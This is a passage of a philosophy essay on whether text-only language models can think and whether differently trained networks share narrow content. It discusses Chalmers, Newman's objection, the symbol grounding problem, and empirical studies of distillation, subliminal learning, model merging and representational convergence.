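A text-only language model has never seen, heard or touched anything, and many critics conclude that it cannot think. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers reconstructs their argument from two premises, that language models have no senses and that thought requires senses. He argues against the second. This matters for narrow content because, if thought requires senses, the twin models have no thoughts whose content they could share.

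### The floating man

In the eleventh century, the Persian philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina) imagined a man who comes into existence all at once, as an adult floating in the air. His eyes are covered, he feels no breeze, and his limbs do not touch one another. Avicenna held that this man would affirm that he exists, but not that he has limbs or that anything exists outside him. On a common reading, Avicenna wanted to show that the self is distinct from the body. Matthew of Aquasparta later used the case to argue that self-consciousness doesn't require sensory knowledge.

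The floating man could see if someone uncovered his eyes, so he has the capacity to sense. Chalmers therefore introduces the pure thinker, a being that thinks but has never had any capacity to sense and has no mental images. He counts a capacity as sensory if it has any one of three features: input from the outside world, sensory experience, or picture-like representation. This makes his task harder, since a pure thinker must lack all three. Language models are not pure thinkers by this definition, because text is input.

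Chalmers doesn't claim that a human being could develop without sensory contact with the world. A baby with no working senses would very probably never learn to think. But even Aristotle and Aquinas, who held that human thought depends on the senses, allowed that God could think without them.

### Is a pure thinker possible?

We can imagine a computer without inputs or outputs that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers' principle is that if something seems conceivable at first, it is possible unless we find a defeater, which is a reason to think that it is either incoherent or conceivable but impossible. Water without hydrogen is conceivable but impossible, if Putnam and Kripke are right.

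A computer without senses might fail to think if thinking has a hidden essence. Scientists might discover that all human thinking involves an underlying state that requires senses, much as they discovered that water is H2O. The computer would then be doing something that only resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that our concept of thinking is not tied so closely to human beings, since a Martian with a very different brain could think. He also says that a machine that schminked would be on a par with a human who thinks.

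Strong concept empiricism holds that every concept consists partly of sensory experience or sensory representation. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Lawrence Barsalou and Jesse Prinz have defended the view for human beings, but Chalmers reports a consensus that people use both sensory and non-sensory representations, and that the evidence on mathematics strongly favours the non-sensory kind. Even if all human concepts were sensory, a machine's might not be, as Barsalou himself allows.

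Strong externalism, the view that all thought depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, would also rule out the computer's arithmetic. But Putnam's arguments concern concepts like "water", and Burge showed that any concept, even "two", *can* depend on a community if the thinker defers to it. Neither philosopher showed that a thinker who defers to nobody needs surroundings to think that two plus two is four.

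Chalmers answers the extended and embodied mind theories in the same way. Some thinking may involve notebooks or bodily movement, but it doesn't follow that all thinking does. He and Andy Clark argued for the extended mind by comparing external aids with processes inside the head, so they assumed that some thinking happens without such aids.

Chalmers admits that these replies are quick. A critic could also question the first step, and say that we have only imagined a machine that manipulates symbols and then added the word "judges". Hattangadi and Schoubye's AND-gate, which has the structure of "and" without meaning "and", suggests that this worry is serious. Chalmers has a partial answer, because he thinks of pure thinkers as conscious beings that experience thinking and reasoning. It is easier to believe that a conscious machine judges, but a language model may not be conscious.

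### What could a pure thinker think?

If pure thinkers are possible, they could think about more than numbers. Chalmers sees no obstacle to a pure thinker thinking "I think, therefore I am", because "I", "think" and "therefore" don't seem to need senses and it is hard to construct a Twin Earth case for them. The same goes for concepts such as "exist", "part", "cause", "law", "chance" and "truth". A pure thinker could use these concepts to think about the outside world. It could suppose that something causes its thoughts, that another thinker exists, or that there are three quantities related by certain laws. If it could also observe its own thoughts, it might develop a small science of why they occur in the order they do.

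A pure thinker could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful". Chalmers compares such a thinker to Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived her whole life in a black and white room. It would probably also lack a full grasp of "walking" and "dancing". It could describe space mathematically, but its concept of space would lack the part of ours that comes from seeing and moving. It couldn't think about Barack Obama, because nothing connects it to him, although it could think of someone who fits a suitable description. Nor could it have our concept of water, only a description such as "the stuff around here with such-and-such properties".

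Chalmers calls such a being a largely structuralist thinker. Structural content concerns how things are related and leaves out what they are like in themselves. A metro map without names has roughly this kind of content. It shows that one station connects to four others, but not which city the station is in.

### Two tiers of concepts

Chalmers's 2021 lecture *Inferentialism, Australian-Style* proposes a source for these contents. It starts from inferentialism, a family of theories that includes Block's. But inferential roles alone leave content badly underdetermined, because we can often swap the contents of many representations without changing any inference. The Othello network had the same problem, since its states could equally represent black discs or white ones.

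Chalmers therefore divides concepts into two tiers. A small number are basic, and most of the others get their content from inferences that lead back to the basic ones. "Knowledge", for example, is governed by rules such as that a false belief isn't knowledge, and that a true, justified belief normally is, unless the believer was merely lucky. Suppose a man reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. His belief is true and justified, but he doesn't know the time, because he was lucky that the clock was right. Rules like these let us classify most cases without defining knowledge. The concept's primary intension is the function that makes the rules without exceptions preserve truth in every scenario, and the rules with exceptions preserve it as widely as possible.

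Chalmers divides basic concepts into two groups. Acquaintance concepts, such as "red" and "conscious", get their content from direct awareness of what they are about. Structural concepts include "not", "number" and "law". He leaves open whether we grasp structural concepts through a kind of intellectual acquaintance or whether their content comes from their inferential roles, as many philosophers think the content of "and" does. A pure thinker would have structural concepts but few acquaintance concepts, perhaps only those for its own consciousness and thoughts.

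His theory uses only a priori inferences, since the inference from "bachelor" to "untidy" shouldn't affect what "bachelor" means. He admits that this may be circular, because whether an inference is a priori seems to depend on the content of the thoughts involved. He suggests identifying these inferences by psychological signs instead, such as whether a thinker finds the inference compelling without relying on any other belief, or would never give it up. He is "far from entirely confident" that this will work.

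It looks harder to identify the inferences that a language model would never give up. An engineer could add more and more contrary text to the prompt and see which inferences the model keeps, but the result might only reflect how far its developers had trained it to agree with users.

### Newman's objection

A more basic worry is that purely structural content may be nearly empty. The mathematician Max Newman raised it in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we can learn only the structure of the physical world from physics. Newman replied that if we claim only that *some* relation with a certain structure holds among things, our claim is true of almost any collection with the right number of members.

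Suppose a pure thinker hypothesizes that exactly three things exist, and that some relation links the first to the second and the second to the third, but links nothing else. This would be true of three books in a row, where the relation is "stands immediately to the left of". Now suppose the world contains only a cup, a shoe and a pear, miles apart and in no particular order. In logic, a relation is often just the set of pairs it holds of, so the pairs (cup, shoe) and (shoe, pear) already make up a relation with the pattern the hypothesis requires.

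The cup, the shoe and the pear form nine ordered pairs, including each object paired with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations among them. Exactly six of these have the required pattern, one for each order in which we can take the objects. Any three objects have six such relations, however they are arranged, so the hypothesis can be false only if the number of things isn't three.

Philosophers of science usually discuss this in terms of a theory's Ramsey sentence, which replaces the theory's special terms with "there are some properties and relations such that". The words for what we can observe usually stay, so the theory must also fit our observations. For this reason, *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) counts it as a confusion to say that Newman reduced such sentences to a claim about how many things there are. But a pure thinker has no observations of the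 outside world, so its thoughts about that world do seem to reduce to such a claim.

The usual reply is to restrict the relations. Chalmers' example of a scientific hypothesis mentions *lawful* relations, and we could similarly require that the first thing affects the second and the second affects the third. The cup, the shoe and the pear then no longer fit, but three falling dominoes do, and so do three neighbours passing on a rumour. The hypothesis still fits many situations, but it can now be false. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* (Lutz 2017) describes a similarly substantial reading of structural knowledge, on which we know how the relations between objects are structured but not which objects they are.

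The reply works only if the thinker's "cause" really means cause. If the concept gets its content only from its place in a pattern of inferences, we could reinterpret it as an arbitrary set of pairs, and the problem would return. David Lewis answered a similar argument of Putnam's by saying that some relations are more natural than others, and that a correct interpretation must give priority to the natural ones. On his view, this requirement is part of what makes an interpretation correct, not another belief that needs interpreting. Exact duplicates would still share their content if the same relations are natural in all their environments.

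Dewar (2017), in *Ramsey equivalence*, argues that Ramsey sentences don't capture a theory's structural content even with the restriction. If they did, two theories would have the same structure exactly when their Ramsey sentences were logically equivalent, and he thinks this consequence makes the account implausible. A defender of Chalmers could accept this, because Chalmers doesn't need a Ramsey sentence to express everything in a thinker's structural concepts, though he does need those concepts to get their content from somewhere.

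### Content that comes from experience

Consciousness is one candidate source of content. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality, such as Terry Horgan, John Tienson, David Pitt and Charles Siewert, hold that mental states are about things because of what it is like to have them. On this view, a visual experience represents a red square because of how things look to the person who has it. Some say the same about thought. Uriah Kriegel argues that thinking has an experience of its own by imagining Zoe, a mathematical genius who has no sensory experience, no pleasure or pain, and no emotions.

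If exact duplicates share all their experiences, content of this kind is narrow. But a network without experience would have no such content, however sensible its output. If experience depended on what a machine is made of, only physical duplicates, not computational ones, would be sure to share such content.

Few philosophers think that a person's experience while thinking about democracy could supply everything her thought represents. Chalmers considers theories based on experience promising for perception but hopeless for concepts this complex. Mendelovici proposes that experience supplies a thin layer of immediate content, and that the rest of a thought's content consists in how the thinker would spell it out in terms of that layer. A network without experience could produce a long explanation of democracy, but on her account the explanation would never reach anything with content of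 its own.

Chalmers doesn't officially require consciousness for thought. He says that pure thinkers are possible even if all conscious experience is sensory, provided that a being without experience can think. But his theory makes this condition hard for a network to meet. If structural concepts depend on intellectual acquaintance, and acquaintance requires consciousness, an unconscious network lacks the basic concepts from which the others are built. If structural concepts get their content from inferential roles alone, an unconscious network may have them, but this account faces Newman's objection.

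### Beings that have only language

Language can also connect a thinker with particular things. Chalmers compares language models with an imaginary "pure thinker/talker", which understands and produces language but has no other senses. After receiving enough sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii", it could start to think about Obama, as we do about people we have only read about, because the word "Obama" reached it through a chain of speakers that leads back to Obama himself. It could acquire "water" in the same way. It could also use "that person" for someone a speaker had pointed out, although it could never point anyone out itself. Its grasp of "red" would still be partial, like Mary's.

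A system that receives only text also has some help with Newman's objection, because its hypotheses about the world have to explain why certain words arrive in certain orders, and an arbitrary set of pairs doesn't cause any text. If the system can think about causes, it can at least think about what produces all these sentences about rain and rivers.

The drawback is that reference becomes wide. Chalmers accepts that two physically identical beings of this kind, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, would refer to different liquids with "water", though in his terms the word would still have the same primary intension for both.

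*Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* concludes only that having no senses beyond text doesn't by itself prevent a language model from thinking. It doesn't claim that language models do think, and it leaves aside other reasons for doubt, including that thought might require biology and that models might lack consciousness or any intention to communicate.

### The case for grounding

The critics' central example comes from Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asked whether a system that knew no language could learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. It could look up any word, but would find only more words it didn't understand. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, but Bender and Koller used the example of an eavesdropping octopus to make a similar case against language models. Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy wrote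 in 2023 that word meaning in both people and machines "must be grounded in perception and action".

A language model's training text contains much more than a dictionary does, including stories, recipes, arguments and instructions. But more text doesn't answer Harnad's objection if the problem is that it is all text. The critics' case is stronger for "coconut" and "red" than for "seven" and "therefore", since it isn't clear how looking at anything would help a system understand the last two.

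Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, accept Harnad's question but reject the requirement that a system have senses. They distinguish five meanings of "grounding" and argue that the important one is referential grounding, a connection between a representation and what it stands for. In their view, some text-only models can have it, particularly those fine-tuned with human feedback, because the models' history relates them to the world in the right way. They argue that adding a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They do not claim that these text-only models understand anything.

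They call the result "intrinsic meaning", which could be misleading here. They mean that the representations have meaning whether or not anybody interprets them, not that every exact duplicate would share it. A footprint records where someone walked even if nobody ever sees it, but an identical mark made by falling stones records no walk. Likewise, a trained model's state for "water" could be about water without users interpreting it, while the same state in an accidental copy would be about nothing. An internalist therefore can't conclude that a model's content is narrow just because it doesn't depend on interpreters.

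### Colours and places in text-only models

Researchers can test how much of the world's structure a model recovers from text. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues gave colour words to three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and compared the activations with CIELAB, a coordinate system designed to reflect how similar colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. Piantadosi and Hill cited this work, but the match was weaker than their use of it may suggest. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) calls the match modest, though statistically significant.

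Ellie Pavlick and colleagues later found, according to Chalmers, that text-only models represent colours and spatial directions in nearly the same arrangement as models that also receive images. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used simple linear probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia models. The activations lay along particular directions, with events roughly in chronological order.

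These results make it less clear what a text-only model lacks. An image file is a list of numbers, and a user could type those numbers into a prompt. Chalmers finds it puzzling that such a small difference in format would decide whether a system has sensory concepts. One option is that neither text-only models nor models that accept images have these concepts. Another is that only models that accept images have them, because images and text play different roles in those models. He tentatively favours a third option, that even a text-only model could have sensory concepts when it processes an image in the form of text.

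Williams, citing Newman among others, warns, however, that structural matches are easy to find. A match might be a coincidence, or it might exist only because patterns in text resemble patterns in the world. If people write about turquoise and teal in similar ways, a model that tracked only word use would still place them close together. A match gives a model's states worldly content only if the model uses the match and the match helps explain why the model succeeds.

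Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to test for this. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from two language models' activations, then pushed the activations towards or away from the correct position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at completing sentences such as "Tokyo is located in the country of". Pushing them closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already near their best. This is fairly good evidence that the models used those activations, but the researchers didn't compare the effect with that of a rival structure based on word use. Williams suggests finding cases where the geographic structure and the word-use structure differ. For example, text may mention Australia alongside Sydney more often than alongside Canberra, so an experimenter could adjust a model's activations to fit either the real capitals or the most common pairings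 and see which change improves its performance more.

To interpret this experiment, we have to know what counts as good performance. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people hadn't yet heard. A model that continued "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would have stated a falsehood but correctly predicted what people write. Williams thinks the model's training settles whether its task is to say what is true or to predict what people write. Ordinary pre-training rewards probable text, while fine-tuning on human ratings can reward true answers.

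## Do networks with different histories share content?

If a model's training determines whether its task is to state truths or to predict text, as Williams thinks, then two networks could compute the same thing but have different tasks. Engineers also often build one model from another, and unrelated models can turn out alike. The table compares four kinds of network with an original, which we can take to be the Earth model.

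| Network | Where its weights come from | How close it is to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental copy | Chance | The weights are identical |
| Distilled model | Training on the original's outputs | The outputs are similar, but the size and internals may differ |
| Merged model | An average of the original's weights and another model's | The weights lie between those of the two parents |
| Separately trained model | Training from scratch | No weight has to match |

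Only the accidental copy is sure to be an exact duplicate of the Earth model, so only it is sure to share all of the Earth model's narrow content. The other three networks might share some of that content, or have content that is merely similar.

### The accidental copy

Suppose an engineer asks the accidental copy whether seven eights are 56. It outputs "yes" through the same activations as the Earth model. If the Earth model's state has any narrow content, the copy's state has the same narrow content. Theories that tie content to a history of selection or learning imply that the copy's state represents nothing. The usual objection is that Davidson's Swampman, who also lacks such a history, seems to think as well as anyone.

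Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, think Nicholas Shea's middle position is useful for AI systems. Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but he thinks they acquire it as Swampman interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops habits that work.

The copy can't do this as it stands, because conversations don't change its weights. If the engineer trains it on feedback, its states may gain content on Shea's account, but its weights will change and it will no longer be a duplicate. Alternatively, she could test it on 1,000 questions and keep it because it answers them well. This small act of selection would provide a standard for mistakes that the copy lacked. If it later output that seven eights are 54, that would be an error, because she kept it for its correct answers.

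But the weights are the same in the evening as in the morning. If the copy acquired content during the day, it did so because of what the engineer did with it, so this content is wide.

### Distillation

In distillation, engineers train a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, usually to get a smaller model that does nearly as well. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compares two methods. With hard labels, the student trains on text the teacher has generated. With soft labels, it learns to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. For example, after "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6%. A hard-label student would usually see only "Canberra", while a soft-label student would also learn that "Sydney" is the likeliest wrong answer.

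A student often has fewer and narrower layers than its teacher, so we can't match the two unit by unit. Even when the two have the same architecture, their internals can differ, as they do in the two skull networks. A good student is at best a rough behavioural duplicate of its teacher, so it may not share the teacher's narrow content.

The student inherits some of its teacher's history. If a word's reference follows a chain of use, the student's "water" leads back through the Earth model to people who wrote about H2O. But an engineer could also distil the accidental copy. The copy generates the same text as the Earth model, so two students with the same starting weights and random seeds would end up identical. The second student's "water" leads back only to a machine that wrote random bits. An externalist who relies on chains of use has to say that "water" refers to H2O for one student and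 to nothing for the other, although both learned from the same words in the same order.

### A preference that travels through numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up traits from data that seems to have nothing to do with them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. The experimenters instruct the teacher to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
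2. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found this when teacher and student started from the same model, but not when they started from different random weights. They also proved that, under certain conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights in the teacher's direction.

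A toy network shows why the starting point could matter. One inner weight, w, feeds two outputs, a number score of 2w and a cat score of 3w. At the start w is 1, so the scores are 2 and 3. Training the teacher raises w to 1.5 and the scores to 3 and 4.5. A student that also starts with w = 1 and learns only to match the teacher's number score has to raise w to 1.5, so its cat score rises to 4.5 as well. A second student starts with the same scores but has a separate weight for each, so its cat score stays at 3 when it learns the number score.

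Later experiments complicate this explanation. Tang and colleagues used small Pythia models with about 160 million weights. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students trained on number lists gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any untreated control did. The median rise among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. So a shared start is not necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger. A shared start gave no consistent advantage when students trained on soft labels, which are the teacher's output probabilities. This is less surprising, because these students can learn from the teacher's probabilities for animal words even when the text never mentions an animal. Leaving those words out of the training reduced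 the effect sharply.

Nief and colleagues regard the effect as a fragile by-product of LoRA, a training method that keeps a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of extra weights to add to them. In their tests the effect was strongest when the extra set was of medium size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student trained with its usual system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its replies with that prompt, but in only 12.9% without it. Tang and colleagues dispute that the effect depends on LoRA, because they obtained it while training all the weights of a Pythia model. The models and methods differ, so both results may be right for the cases they cover.

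The evidence suggests that a teacher's preference for cats changes how often it generates certain numbers, at least in Pythia models, rather than putting a hidden message about cats in its number lists. Tang and colleagues made artificial lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies as the teacher's. These lists produced 40–92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in models from another family.

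Whatever concept of a cat the student has came from its earlier training, and the lists changed only how readily it outputs the word. The experiments are therefore evidence of shared causes. Teacher and student react alike to the same numbers because they started out alike, and this would be true whether or not their states had content.

### Merging

Engineers can also combine two models by averaging their weights. This usually works only if both models were trained further from the same one, for example one on medicine and the other on law. Averaging can fail badly even for two networks that compute the same function. A small network that computes ReLU(2x) − ReLU(3x) has input weights 2 and 3 and output weights 1 and −1. Swapping its two units changes the input weights to 3 and 2 and the output weights to −1 and 1, but leaves the function the same. Averaging the two versions gives input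 weights of 2.5 and 2.5 and output weights of 0 and 0, so the merged network outputs 0 for every input.

Merging the twin models by averaging their weights would leave the weights unchanged, because they are identical. The merged model's history, however, would include writers on both planets. On Putnam's account, "water" would have covered both liquids if Earth's lakes had held some of each, and a similar rule would make the merged model's "water" cover H2O and XYZ. All four networks considered so far have the same weights, so any narrow content is the same in all of them. But according to a historical theory of reference, "water" refers to H2O in one, XYZ in another, both liquids in the merged model, and nothing in the fourth.

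A merged model is harder to interpret when its parents differ. One team could train a model further on medical notes from Burge's actual community, and another could train the same model on notes from the community that also uses "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh. The first model would fairly consistently reject arthritis in the thigh, and the second would accept it. Merging them by averaging their weights doesn't in general average what they compute, and there is no policy halfway between theirs. The merged model might accept arthritis in the thigh, reject it, or vary with the wording of the question. Both parents helped to cause its state for "arthritis", but we can't tell from that which parent's concept it has, if it has either.

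### When are two contents similar?

Narrow content is defined in terms of exact duplicates, but thinkers who aren't duplicates can share it too. Two people who know that 2 + 2 = 4 are not duplicates, yet their thoughts have the same primary intension. Thinkers may also share content only partly, and Cappelen and Dever mention two ways to understand this. One is that their contents are similar. Frege thought it unlikely that two speakers attach exactly the same sense to a name, but held that they can communicate if the senses are similar. The other is that their contents overlap, as when a description in words captures part of what a painting represents. A small student network might have a coarser version of its teacher's content, with one concept of a tree where the teacher distinguishes elms from beeches.

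It is hard to measure how much content two networks share. If narrow contents are primary intensions, we could count how often two of them agree. Suppose two networks agree about "water is XYZ" in three scenarios and disagree only about a fourth, in which the lakes changed from H2O to XYZ in 1900. They agree in 75% of the scenarios. But we could divide the fourth scenario into five, in which the lakes changed in 1800, 1850, 1900, 1950 or 2000. If the networks disagree about all five, they agree in three scenarios out of eight, or 37.5%. The networks have not changed, and neither way of counting is the correct one. We could give more weight to more likely scenarios, but we would have to choose whose probabilities to use.

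Conceptual roles raise a different difficulty, which comes from holism. To compare the role of "water" in two networks, we have to know which state in the second network corresponds to the first one's state for "river", and that depends in turn on how other states correspond, so it is hard to know where to start. Researchers who compare networks usually avoid this by giving both networks the same inputs and pairing the states that each input produces, without first comparing the states' roles.

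Unlike identity, similarity is also not transitive. If A has the same content as B, and B the same as C, then A has the same content as C. But a model's state for "water" may change very little with each minute of training and still, after a month, have little in common with the original state. A theorist could say that states share content to a degree, but then she can't also use "the same content" to sort thoughts into fixed types, as Fodor wanted psychologists to do.

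She also has to decide what should be similar. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish four features of a state: it carries information, the information is relevant to the system's goals, it is in a format the system could use, and the system actually uses it. Carrying information doesn't determine content by itself. Their example is someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. The wearer's visual states carry as much information about where things are as before, but she reaches to the left for an object on her right, and it is natural to say that she now misrepresents its position. A measure that compared only the information in her states with and without the glasses would find no difference.

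### Recognising a unit by its relations

Lässig's *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) is the most direct attempt to find content in a network's weights alone. The same string of bits can be a picture or a piece of music, depending on the program that reads it, but Lässig argues that a brain state of seeing a red square can't equally well be a state of seeing a green triangle. If that is because such states fix their own contents, the contents are narrow. He proposes that the relations among a system's states might fix these contents, and tests whether the relations in trained networks are specific enough to do so.

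He used small networks that classify images of handwritten digits. Each has 784 input units, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, two layers of 50 hidden units, and ten output units, one for each digit. He trained 1,000 networks in the standard way and another 1,000 with dropout, a technique that switches off a random 20% of the hidden units at each step of training. He left a third group of 1,000 untrained. The two trained groups classified digits about equally well.

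He then shuffled a network's ten output units and tried to work out which digit each unit stood for, using only the similarities between the units' incoming weights. If the units for 4 and 9 respond to nearly the same hidden units, their similarity is close to 1. In an invented example with three units, the similarities are 0.8 for 4 and 9, 0.3 for 4 and 1, and 0.5 for 9 and 1. Someone who expects this pattern can tell the three units apart in a shuffled network. She couldn't do this with only two units, because they have just one similarity, which is the same in either order.

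Lässig's main method was to average the similarities in five networks whose units' identities he knew, compare a test network with this average in all 3,628,800 possible orders of its ten units, and choose the order that fitted best. This correctly identified every unit in ten test networks trained with dropout and 38% of the units in ten trained in the standard way, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

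In a second method, Lässig trained another network on 800 of the classifiers to guess a unit's digit from the similarities between output units. On new classifiers, it was right about 75% of the time if they had been trained with dropout and 25% if they had been trained in the standard way. It did much worse when it received only the target unit's similarities to the other nine, so the similarities among those nine also matter. Matching also worked well between networks with different numbers of hidden units. Lässig suggests that dropout prevents a network from relying on single hidden units, so the output units for similar-looking digits come to share many hidden units.

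He also tried to recover the positions of the input units from the weights. The best result, an R² of 0.844, came from networks with standard training, while dropout gave 0.695. (An R² of 1 would be perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.) He recovered only a pixel's distance from the centre of the image, which doesn't fix its position, since most pixels share their distance with at least seven others.

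Perfect identification doesn't show that these networks fix their own contents, because the matching depends on reference networks whose labels Lässig already knew. Someone with a single network and nothing to compare it with could describe the relations among its ten units, but couldn't learn from them that a particular unit stands for 3. On a planet where people write the shape "3" for the number seven, networks trained on the same images would have the same similarities among their units. If we used those networks as the reference, we would conclude that the unit stands for seven.

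Lässig anticipates part of this objection. He replies that his methods find a structure already in the networks, whereas the rules for reading a picture file impose one. He is right about the structure, and his result does rule out some reinterpretations. After dropout, no reordering of the ten units fits the reference pattern as well as the correct order does, whereas the squares f5 and c4 can be swapped in a network that plays Othello perfectly. But Lässig also concedes that he measured the uncertainty that remains once we know the context, including that the network classifies digits. Without that knowledge, Newman's objection still applies, because ten units with a certain pattern of similarities could stand for many things besides digits.

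The 100% and 38% figures warrant caution because they come from ten test networks each, the networks have only about 42,000 weights, and the work is a single-author preprint. Ordinary training, which is closer to how most people would build such a classifier, gave the much weaker result. The experiments show shared structure, which arises partly because every network in a group learned from the same images with the same labels.

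### Do separately trained models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, models' representations become more alike as the models improve, even if one model learned from images and another from text, because all the representations approach a single statistical model of the world. If the hypothesis is right, networks with quite different histories might come to share content.

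One test compares a vision model's activations on 1,024 photographs with a language model's activations on their captions. For each photograph, a researcher finds the ten others with the most similar activations in the vision model, does the same for its caption in the language model, and counts how many photograph-caption pairs appear in both lists. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of these neighbours by chance. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities among all the items at once.

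*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that much of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. CKA scores tend to rise when models have more activations per layer, even if the models have nothing in common. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 30 and 40 layers, that makes 1,200 comparisons, so the best score can be high by luck, and this is more likely with deeper models because there are more comparisons.

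To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the pairing of images and captions, recalculated the scores and counted only the similarity above what shuffled pairs produce. Before the correction, CKA scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in the scores with model size. The correlation between shared-neighbour scores and capability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models' representations converge on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart items are, and they call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

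However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that the correction can remove a real trend when researchers apply it to the best of many layer comparisons. For one family of language models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 with model size into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in CKA remained positive, so they regard convergence of the whole structure as an open question.

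Shi and colleagues also examined a rival study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, in which the overlap of neighbours collapsed when the researchers used many more items. Part of the explanation is that an item's ten nearest neighbours resemble it more closely in a larger set. Among 1,000 photographs, the ten nearest to a beagle might be other dogs. Among a million, they might all be beagles facing left, and two models can both group dogs together without both grouping beagles by the direction they face. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the set, the overlap stayed nearly stable for some models.

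*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise distinguishes agreement about relations from agreement about distances. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but asks what the models are converging towards. So few participants deny that models share some structure, and the dispute is mostly about how much.

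Shared structure can arise without any learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA score of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Some of the higher score may be the chance similarity that Gröger and colleagues describe. Even so, the untrained networks shared the general design of a transformer but had learned nothing about the world, so a high score alone can't be evidence of shared content.

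Landau and Keren argue that better measurements wouldn't settle whether two networks share content, because of what Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose one of a model's states is active for pictures of dogs and also for pictures of horses in poor light. The state might represent dogs and misrepresent the horses, or it might correctly represent things that are either dogs or dimly lit horses. If a second model groups the same pictures together, the two agree perfectly, but both interpretations remain possible for each. Landau and Keren recommend studying how each system uses its states, since that may settle what would count as an error.

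Agreement between a vision model and a language model is still better evidence than agreement between two language models, because photographs and captions have so little in common. When a model of pixels and a model of words place the same items together, the most likely explanation is the scenes themselves. But people also choose what to photograph and how to describe it, so some of the agreement may come from human habits. Lakes of XYZ also look just like lakes of H2O, so a language model trained on Twin Earth would match a vision model trained on Earth's photographs as well as our own language models do.

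### Translating between models without a dictionary

Comparisons with shared inputs depend on someone pairing up the items, and Lässig's matching needed labelled networks. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used neither paired items nor labelled networks. They worked with models that turn a passage of text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Two such models usually give the same passage completely different numbers.

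The researchers took a million passages for one model and a different million for the other, and trained a translator between the two sets of embeddings. Nothing told the translator which passage any embedding came from. Its training had several aims at once:

- Translated embeddings should be hard to tell from genuine ones, according to other networks trained to spot the difference.
- An embedding translated into the second model's numbers and back again should end up where it began.
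- Embeddings that are close together should still be close together after translation.

They tested it on passages of the same general kind. For each translated embedding, they checked whether the nearest of 8,192 genuine embeddings in the second model belonged to the same passage. It did in 82–100% of cases, depending on the pair of models.

The results varied between pairs of models. Three of the models were built on the same earlier language model, BERT, and among them the nearest embedding was the right one in at least 99% of cases without translation, probably because of this common ancestry. For the other pairs, untranslated embeddings gave about 0%, so correct matches depended on the translator. Performance varied enormously on medical records, which differ from the passages the translator had learned from. Two of the BERT-based models still matched perfectly, but one translation between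 models with different ancestors found the right record only 1% of the time. The training is also unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts for each pair.

For familiar text, this is the strongest evidence here that separately trained models share structure, because the translator had to find the correspondence from the shape of the two sets of embeddings alone. It is also evidence that the models share what Baker and colleagues call usable format, as well as information. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings from a model they treated as unknown into the embedding space of a model they could query, then used tools made for the second model to infer such things as the topic of a private email.

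Someone still has to know what the second model's embeddings stand for. The researchers knew because they could give that model any text and look at the resulting embedding. A translator between two unknown models would show which embeddings correspond, but not what either set is about.

If engineers on Earth and Twin Earth each trained their own embedding model on text from before chemistry, the same method would produce a translator that maps Earth's embedding of "the lake is full of water" to Twin Earth's embedding of the same sentence. The researchers' test would count this as a correct match, although Earth's sentence is about H2O and Twin Earth's is about XYZ.
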